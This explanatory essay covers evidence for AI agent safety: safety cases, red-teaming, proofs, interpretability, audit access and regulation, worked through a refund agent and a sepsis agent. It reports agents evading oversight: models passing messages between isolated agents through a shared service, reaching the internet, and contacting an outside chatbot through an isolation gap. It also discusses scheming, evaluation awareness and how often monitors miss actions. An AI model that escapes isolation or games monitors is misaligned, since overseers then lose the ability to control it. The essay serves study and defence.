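| Manipulation rarely wins a refund that the shop does not owe | 3,000 clean red-team trials, and a failed campaign by attackers who had found planted faults | A new attack may work every time, or the agent may have recognised the tests |
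| Staff would agree with nearly all of the agent's refunds | A review of 300 refunds, two of them wrong | Next year's customers may behave differently |
| The agent's judgement depends on evidence about the goods, and not on tone or the mere presence of an order number | Swapped photographs and order numbers, and changes to internal features, with controls | The judgement may depend on something that nobody varied |

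Two wrong refunds in 300 give a 95% upper bound of about 2.1%, or 210 wrong refunds a year, which would cost £8,400. The clean trials give a bound of 0.1%, or 100 manipulated conversations, which would cost another £4,000. The total of £12,400 is within the £15,000, but the second bound covers only attacks like those in the trials.

The shop can limit the damage from other attacks by having the guard also send all further refunds to a human once the day's total reaches £2,000. Engineers can prove that the guard enforces this limit because it only has to add up payments. An ordinary day's refunds come to about £1,100, so a fraudster with a trick that always works could take about £900 a day. That would use up the remaining £2,600 in about three days, so staff need to investigate unusually high totals sooner than that.

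The fourth claim doesn't change the arithmetic, but it supports the third, because an agent that judges by evidence about the goods is more likely to stay accurate when customers change. A shop could omit the fourth claim, approve the agent for a month at a time, and keep reviewing refunds, but a hospital could not accept a month of wrong decisions.

The shop needs all of the first three claims to be true. If each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%.

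### When an explanation is good enough

The interpretability claim needs its own argument, and *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable one. The claim that a system is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context" has three parts. The method must give the type of explanation the claim requires and be faithful to the system. The explanation must reach the right people at the right time and place. Those people must be able to understand its format.

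Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease, which consists of two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians see the map with every diagnosis, and the two steps resemble their own way of working. Ward and Habli count the two steps as a faithful explanation of the system's logic because they are the system's actual structure. They acknowledge that neither network is interpreted, so a doctor with a correct map still can't tell how the second network got from the map to the diagnosis.

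The shop could copy this design. One model would read the customer's message and photograph and fill in a form stating what went wrong, when it started and what the picture shows. A second model would decide from the form alone. Anger could then affect the decision only through what the first model writes in the form, which staff can read. Engineers could also prove that the second model receives nothing else. This may well take less work than searching a network for an anger feature, but a subtle bias in how the first model fills in the form could still affect the decision.

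Ward and Habli also warn that explanations can mislead people even when they score well for fidelity. They may miss what causes a decision, several different explanations may fit equally well, and a small change to the input may produce a different explanation. The safety case should therefore list the faithfulness tests an explanation has passed.

### When results conflict

| Conflict | What to believe for now | What to do next |
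|---|---|---|
| The model check passed, then an attack succeeded | The attack | Suspend the claim. Find what the formal model left out, or what harm the specification allowed. Repair the fault, run the check again and search for new attacks. |
| Tests were clean, but the internals look alarming | Neither, until someone knows how often the alarm is false | Suppress the suspicious representation, with controls, and see whether behaviour changes. Build more realistic tests. Reduce the agent's permissions in the meantime. |
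| The explanation is reassuring, but the agent behaved badly | The behaviour | Treat the explanation as unfaithful or incomplete. Edit the inputs and rerun the agent to find the cause. Recheck other claims that rest on the same method. |

A claim about a rate can still hold after one successful attack. If the red team had manipulated the refund agent once in 3,000 trials, the upper bound would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the expected cost of wrong refunds to roughly £14,700. A second success would have raised the cost above £15,000. The team should investigate even one success, because the same trick may work every time.

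The hardest case is an agent that passes its tests but has alarming internals. Suppose the chance of a hidden flaw is 5.3% after clean tests. The shop then uses the detector from the trial with planted flaws, which flagged 80% of flawed agents and 30% of sound ones. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the red team's, a flag raises the chance of a flaw to about 13%. The alarm is still probably false, but the risk has more than doubled. A developer who dismisses the alarm because the tests were clean is counting the tests twice, since the 5.3% already includes them.

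Anthropic ran into the third conflict after the Mythos 5 incident, when experiments undermined the model's written statements that everything was a simulation.

### What a second clean result adds

The 5.3% comes from considering 1,000 hypothetical agents, 100 of which have a hidden flaw, so the prior chance is 10%. Red-teaming finds half of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. That leaves 950 agents with clean results, and 50 of them (5.3%) are flawed.

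If the shop also adds an internals check that misses 60% of flaws, again with no false alarms, the check will find 40 of the original 100. Its value to the shop depends on which 40 it finds.

| Flaws found among the 50 that red-teaming missed | Flawed agents among those with two clean results | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |
| 20, as expected if the errors are independent | 30 of 930 | 3.2% |
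| 40 | 10 of 910 | 1.1% |

If the supplier reports only that the check finds 40% of flaws, the shop can't tell which row applies. To find out, it could have someone plant flaws in copies of the agent, let the red team attack them, and run the internals check on the copies whose flaws the red team missed. It would also need to run the check on sound copies to see how often it flags them by mistake. If it flagged 30% of them, the chance of a flaw after two clean results would be 4.5% in the independent case, instead of 3.2%.

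The methods are likely to miss the same flaw if they share a blind spot. If researchers study only activations recorded during the red team's tests, interpretability and red-teaming will both miss a fault triggered only by an unusual gift-note phrase that the red team never tried. Similarly, if the red team scores its attacks with the model checker's own formula, both would accept "John Doe, 12345" as a verified customer. But if the red team missed a flaw because the agent recognised the tests, an internals check might be unusually good at finding it. Whether the methods miss the same flaw therefore depends on the type of flaw as well as on the methods.

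### Are the errors independent?

Nobody appears to have measured how often proofs, red-teaming and interpretability miss the same problems. The closest evidence concerns checks that run while an agent works. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the roughly 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%.

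This suggests that two checks of different kinds overlap less than two of the same kind. Yang acknowledges that it doesn't prove the rules and judges are independent, since the formal test for independence failed. No attacker adapted to the checks, and the rules missed 53% of a set of actions they were not written for. Yang also found that a check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to its value alongside others. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had let through.

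An earlier study that Yang cites is less reassuring. It examined a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks, in which every layer depended on the same target model and some layers probed that model's hidden states. The correlations between the layers' misses ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. Interpretability and red-teaming also examine the same network, so a developer shouldn't assume that they are independent just because one looks at activations and the other at behaviour. The study covered live filters, though, and an audit before release might give different results. Misses can also be correlated without any shared mechanism, because some cases are hard for every method.

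Small overlaps matter most when each check is good. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which independent safety techniques would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, explains why engineers distrust such figures. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that two barriers fail separately, and q the chance that one cause defeats both. The chance that both fail is

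q + (1 − q) · q₁ · q₂

If q₁ and q₂ are each 1% and the two events are independent, the chance of both happening is 0.01%. A common cause with a probability of 0.1% raises that chance to 0.11%, which is eleven times as high.

In July 2026, OpenAI had a common-cause failure in which one internal service for software components undermined two separations that a safety case might have counted as two barriers. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models passed messages between supposedly isolated agents by writing files to the service. They also reached the internet through it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

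### Safety cases at AISI and OpenAI

In August 2024, AISI set out to write "sketches" of safety cases for AI systems more capable than any at the time. It expected full cases to combine empirical, conceptual and mathematical arguments with the failure of a well-motivated red team and evidence about the company and the deployment. It did not think anyone could yet build a full case for risks such as loss of control. It still planned to make the sketches detailed, even where this required guesswork, because readers can find holes in a detailed argument more easily than in a general one. For red-teaming, the details include what the attackers were allowed to do, such as whether they could keep refining an attack. AISI's partners included Apollo Research, for evaluations based on interpretability.

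In September 2026, after incidents of its own, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face.

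OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company handles a model in research, in use by its own staff and after public release. Before each move to the next stage, the model must pass a safety review that assesses both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. As 日本時事新聞 reports it, the evidence includes:

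- tests of alignment, and of how easily monitors can detect misconduct, for example because the model writes its intentions in its chain of thought
- replays of logged work from Codex, the company's programming agent, to see how the new model behaves in the same situations
- automated attacks before public release, and tests by outsiders for the most capable models
- a review of the alerts that monitors raised while staff were using the model.

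The newspaper's account doesn't mention proofs or interpretability. Nearly everything on the list is behavioural evidence, so evaluation awareness could weaken several items at once. It should affect replayed work and alerts from real use less than it affects invented tests.

Besides that evidence, OpenAI's process relies on isolation and monitoring during research, because the company says it cannot yet rely on alignment to prevent harm at that stage. In September, an agent found a gap in the isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot, but in this case the monitoring did not also fail. A monitor detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, although the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

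### Advocacy and independent review

A developer that writes a safety case for its own product wants to conclude that the product is safe. It also chooses the claims, the tests and the wording, so the case can become one-sided. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for the bureaucratic version of this problem, in which the document merely approves a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence.

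Feakins and colleagues think this criticism fits many of the cases that AI researchers have written, but not the method itself. A proper case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because the test planes didn't crash. This reply is sound but incomplete. Starting early gives a developer more chances to find problems, but the developer may still not want to find them.

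Independent review deals with that more directly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that such harm would require both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert, and that tests showed the model lacked at least one. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the system was unsafe.

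They found that the case did not define "severe harm" or say whether "the model" included its tools and memory. They also challenged the premise about stealth by citing two accidents that involved no stealth, only access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software release. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

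The reviewers judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim about real deployment, partly because several of them overlapped. Because of this overlap, they also declined to multiply probabilities. They argued that black-box behavioural tests alone cannot justify a decision with this much at stake.

Some of these gaps may reflect what Google DeepMind chose to publish. The reviewers had little contact with the company, could not tell whether it had used the case to approve a release, and had to supply their own definition of severe harm. They praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticize.

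Reviewers also depend on what the developer lets them see. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring on site, under rules about scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

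The Gemini review took about four person-months, far more work than a shop would put into reviewing a refund agent. But the shop could borrow one of its techniques, the counter-case, in which a reviewer writes the best argument that the system is not safe enough. For the refund agent, it might begin with a thief who knows Ana's name and postcode, passes the identity check and reports a leaking kettle with a convincing photograph. The shop would then pay the wrong person, even though the guard worked exactly as proved.

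## What regulators, buyers, auditors and users should demand

A reviewer can write a counter-case only from what the supplier is willing to show. Some researchers therefore want laws or contracts to require interpretability, or at least to give outsiders access to an AI model's internals. Others argue that people can reasonably trust a system they don't understand if it is reliable, and that a general requirement would do more harm than good.

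### Risks that opacity hides

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the broadest argument for examining a model's internal workings. He points out that developers train a language model instead of programming each of its behaviours, so they cannot say precisely why it makes a particular choice. This makes harmful behaviour hard to predict. It also makes the danger hard to demonstrate, because a deceptive model could look harmless in ordinary tests. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of faults, and he thinks one is very likely within five to ten years.

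Amodei nevertheless opposes requiring such scans by law for now, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wants companies to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, so his doubts about a mandate deserve more weight than his enthusiasm for the science. Events have supported those doubts. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but in its report on the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, it described the evidence from its internal tools as inconclusive on its own.

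### What auditors need to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make a more specific demand. They distinguish several levels of access, which would show an auditor different things about the refund agent:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could show about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The agent's response to any input | Whether a threat or a forged photograph wins a payment |
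| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | How close the agent came to paying a claim it refused |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Whether a feature for anger changes decisions |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Whether a payment route bypasses the guard |

An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows which inputs the auditor uses can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use this to guide the search for failures. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability that safety training had suppressed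 comes back.

Part of this argument is now weaker. White-box attacks have the clearest advantage in image recognition, where a program can adjust each pixel slightly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that text is harder to attack this way and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red have since become much better at writing such prompts, so an auditor with a good attacking model and plenty of queries can now find more flaws without the weights.

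Evaluation awareness is a stronger reason for white-box access today. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it works for any type of system and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the agent can tell an audit from real use. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since the minimum access for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

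White-box access also leaves some questions open. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample replies. But a capable model usually represents what a user has just told it, so the auditor will rarely get this result. When a classifier can tell, the auditor must find out whether the model uses the information, which requires interventions with controls.

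Outside-the-box access, which includes code and training data, may give auditors of agents the most useful evidence for the effort. An auditor who read the code could have found the missing check in Meta's recovery tool without seeing any weights. Training data explained why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their tools through an interface on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's premises under confidentiality rules. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors, about 300 in number, visit nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, whom American law requires to avoid conflicts of interest. The on-site assessments that OpenAI announced in November are an early trial of this approach.

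### Readable models for serious decisions

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects to building an unreadable model and then a second model to explain it. If the explanation always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell when.

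An explanation can predict every output and still give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated its scores with a simple model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

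Rudin would replace such tools with models that people can read. One such model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

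Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stricter one would ban an unreadable model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would make anyone who introduces an unreadable model report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that the ban could discourage useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. The milder law is easier to defend because it gives buyers the evidence they need to decide whether the unreadable model is worth having.

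Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. A customer's complaint is free text, but the shop might use one model to turn it into a form and another to decide from the form. In that case, the shop could ask the supplier to compare the second model with a readable one. The sepsis policy, which chooses a dose from 47 measurements, is even closer to Rudin's cases.

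### Trust without explanation

Opponents of a general demand for interpretability often cite medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and nobody is certain how lithium stabilises mood, but experience and trials showed that both drugs helped patients. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a plausible theory suggested that this would prevent recurrence, and they changed their practice only after clinical trials refuted it. These opponents argue that regulators should approve an AI system for the specific tasks at which it has proved accurate, and that preferring a readable but less accurate system could lead to deaths.

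The comparison with drugs has limits because aspirin stays the same molecule, while a supplier may replace the model inside an agent every few months. After a replacement, a long record of good results comes from a product the hospital no longer uses.

Checking only a model's accuracy can miss problems. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate, a neural network, gave asthma patients a lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Opponents answer that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for other purposes, such as deciding who needs care.

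That answer is correct, but somebody still has to notice the difference. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its accuracy. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home might have discovered the problem only when patients died, whereas examining what the model had learned was a way to find it without putting patients at risk.

*Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms and is often wanted only as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. People who demand it may overlook better ways to reach the same end. To check that calm and angry customers have the same chance of a refund, for example, the shop can rewrite past messages in a different tone and compare the decisions. Any demand for interpretability should therefore name its purpose. The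 objection is weaker where there is no other way to achieve that purpose, as may be true of detecting a hidden objective.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a theory of when people may rely on a computation that they cannot follow. Their subject is computer simulation. A process is opaque to people who cannot access and check every step that justifies its result. They argue that scientists may still believe the result if the process is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They describe four sources of evidence for reliability, each of which has a counterpart for the refund agent:

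- Verification and validation: a proof about the guard, and a comparison of the agent's refunds with the decisions of experienced staff.
- Robustness: whether agents built on different language models reach the same decision about the same claim.
- Track record: how well this version of the agent has performed so far.
- Expert knowledge: the opinion of people who know the business. Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own.

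They also require a reason to think that the checking method is reliable. A simulation with random starting conditions, for example, is trustworthy only if its random-number generator works. For a red team, that reason can come from a trial that tests whether the team finds planted faults.

Explanations can also make people trust a system they should doubt. Rudin gives the example of heat maps showing which parts of a dog photograph a network relied on. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so a user who saw only the first would think the network had a sensible reason. In a randomised experiment with 457 American clinicians, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed some of them predictions from a deliberately biased AI system. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the clinicians also saw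 heat maps, it fell by 9.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The heat maps had not reliably alerted them to the bias. Both examples used simple heat maps, and a better explanation might have helped.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position between the two camps, arguing that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a system works beyond its training data or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. This standard is more useful than a general demand for explanations because a hospital can test whether an explanation serves either purpose.

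### Does a proof strengthen the case against interpretability?

A proof is the best example for defenders of reliability, because the shop can rely on a verified guard without understanding anything about the language model. Durán and Formanek rank verification above expert opinion because it rests on mathematics.

Even the proof is opaque in their sense. Nobody will read the 600,000 lines Claude wrote about a single program. People accept the result because a small proof checker accepted it, and they have good reasons to think the checker is reliable.

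But verification, as Durán and Formanek define it, shows only that software matches a mathematical model. Checking whether that model matches the world is validation, and a proof does not help with that. A proof therefore strengthens the case against demanding interpretability for the identity rule, which ordinary software enforces, but not for the entitlement rule, which depends on the language model's judgement.

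### Will evidence from inside a model persuade anyone?

Suppose an auditor with full access finds something alarming in a model's activations. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to limit the harm a misaligned AI system could do, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that this finding alone is unlikely to lead to strong action. Withdrawing a valuable model is expensive, and most of the people who would have to agree cannot judge a claim that a "deception probe" gave a suspicious reading. Redwood Research thinks this would be true even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. To convince enough people, the evidence must eventually rest on behaviour they can understand.

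Anthropic's investigation of the Mythos 5 incident relied mainly on behaviour, which fits this argument. However, the evidence from the model's internals was weak, so the incident does not show how people would respond to strong evidence of that kind.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for evidence from a model's internals. It can lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, although they must show that they did not search so hard that any model would have failed. It can help establish whether apparent sabotage was deliberate. A developer's staff could tighten controls in response to a detector's warning without having to convince anyone else. Companies could also commit in advance to a particular response to such a warning.

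Commitments of this kind would suit contracts and regulations if the response to a flag fits the detector's accuracy. If one agent in ten is flawed, 77% of the flags from the detector in the trial with planted flaws are false, so withdrawing the agent after every flag would usually remove a sound one. Halving the refund limit and reviewing more refunds until the supplier has investigated would be more sensible, since this does little harm if the flag is false.

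One reader of the essay replied that interpretability researchers should treat it as a challenge to explain more clearly to the relevant people why a suspicious reading is alarming. Measured error rates might help more than clearer language. Juries accept DNA matches although few jurors could check the chemistry, and people could come to trust a detector in a similar way if it had a good record on planted flaws. Another reader questioned the suggestion that developers might improve a model by working against a detector, because the model could learn to hide the problem from the detector while still having it. Redwood Research had already said that this use depends on how robust the detector is.

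### What the rules ask for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to interpret its output correctly. None of these articles requires anyone to explain a network's internal computations, and the Act does not require formal proof. However, Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

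European law also gives rights to the people affected. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions that organisations make with high-risk systems. The GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, restricts decisions made solely by machines. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate or complete. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in a case about a customer who failed an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

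American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not require interpretability, formal proof or red-teaming. Under certain conditions, developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring. This duty depends on the model's behavior, so an alarming finding about its internals would not be enough by itself. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and also leaves the choice of methods to the developer. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The level of access matters because a duty to hire an auditor does not by itself determine whether the auditor may examine a model's internals.

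The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against unintended system access among the accord's standards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six signatories have since agreed on dates. By 31 December they are to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board-level review. None of these dated commitments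 mentions interpretability, proof or red-teaming, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

European aviation guidance comes closest to asking for all three kinds of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency asks for explanations that let engineers and accident investigators analyse how a system reached its output, and that give pilots relevant information in time to act on it. It discusses formal methods as one way to verify a trained model, and asks developers to test robustness in adverse conditions. The guidance is not legally binding. Aviation regulators usually deal with narrower systems than a language-model agent, which makes these requests easier to meet.

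### What each party can reasonably request

A request for evidence should depend on how much harm the agent could do and which questions the other evidence leaves unanswered. The table compares the refund agent with a hospital agent that reads a sepsis patient's measurements and recommends doses for a doctor to approve.

| Who is asking | Refund agent | Sepsis agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Reports of serious incidents, and the right to inspect after one | Trial results, a comparison with a readable policy, and the power to order access to internals |
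| Auditor | The code, all payment routes, the test records and plenty of queries | The same, plus weights, activations and training data in a secure setting |
| Buyer | The premises of the proof, the test results and notice of changes | The same, plus results from similar hospitals |
| Affected person | A specific reason, and a human who can change the decision | A doctor who can discuss the treatment and reject the recommendation |

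The shop probably employs nobody who could analyse the supplier's model weights, so it has little use for them. It should ask the supplier to state the verified rule in plain words, with examples of what the rule allows and forbids, and to list everything the proof assumes about the identity check and the payment software. The test report should give the number of independent trials, the effort allowed per attack, the share of planted faults that the red team found, and any estimate of how often the agent recognised a test. The contract should require the supplier to repeat the relevant checks whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

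The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that American federal agencies prefer more interpretable AI systems when buying for high-stakes work, and suggests that a lack of understanding of how a system works should count against a bid. It also says that nobody yet has a good way to rank systems by interpretability. Without a ranking, such a preference could reward the supplier with the most impressive demonstration.

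A buyer can estimate the cost of opacity without a ranking by working out how much extra checking the system needs. Suppose two refund agents have the same price. One writes its findings on a form that staff can read, so the shop needs to review 100 refunds a month. The other gives only its decision, so the shop needs to review 400. If each review costs £3, the second agent costs £900 a month more.

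If the agent refuses Ana's claim, she needs a reason that she can dispute. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) examines whether the explanations that researchers produce are useful to people in her position. Ana could respond to "The photograph shows no leak" by sending a better photograph or a short video, but a list of active features would not help her. The agent's stated reason may not be the real one, but the shop can test it by running the claim again with a photograph that does show a leak. If the agent still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete, and a person should decide the claim.

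This test needs no access to the model's internals. But Rudin warns that such "what if" explanations are generally not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person. For a low-stakes decision, such as one about a kettle, one useful reason and a human who can overrule the agent are enough.

The sepsis agent could kill someone, and a clinical trial, the usual alternative to interpretability, needs many patients to detect small differences. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a survival rate of 87.5% from one of 82.5%, researchers need about 800 patients in each group. To distinguish 87.5% from 86.5%, they need about 18,000 in each, more than the roughly 17,000 patients whose data underlie the whole formal model. A regulator should still insist on a trial, since nothing else measures the effect on real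 patients, but a trial of realistic size could miss a small overall harm or a large harm to an uncommon type of patient.

The regulator could also apply Rudin's milder proposal. The supplier would train a readable policy, such as a short decision tree, and Storm would calculate its survival rate in the same formal model. If the tree reached 87.0%, the network's advantage would be only half a percentage point. Changing the threshold for rare treatments moved the best possible rate in that model by eight points, so half a point would be a poor reason to choose a policy that doctors cannot read. If the tree reached 82%, the hospital would have a reason to consider the network, and the auditor would need to study what it depends on.

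The auditor would first test the policy's heavy use of the last fluid dose, which requires the network itself and patient records from hospitals where doctors give fluids differently. The doctor at the bedside needs only the recommended dose, the measurements that would change it, and a warning when the patient is unlike those in the training data. Before buying a display that shows this information, the hospital should show doctors some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.
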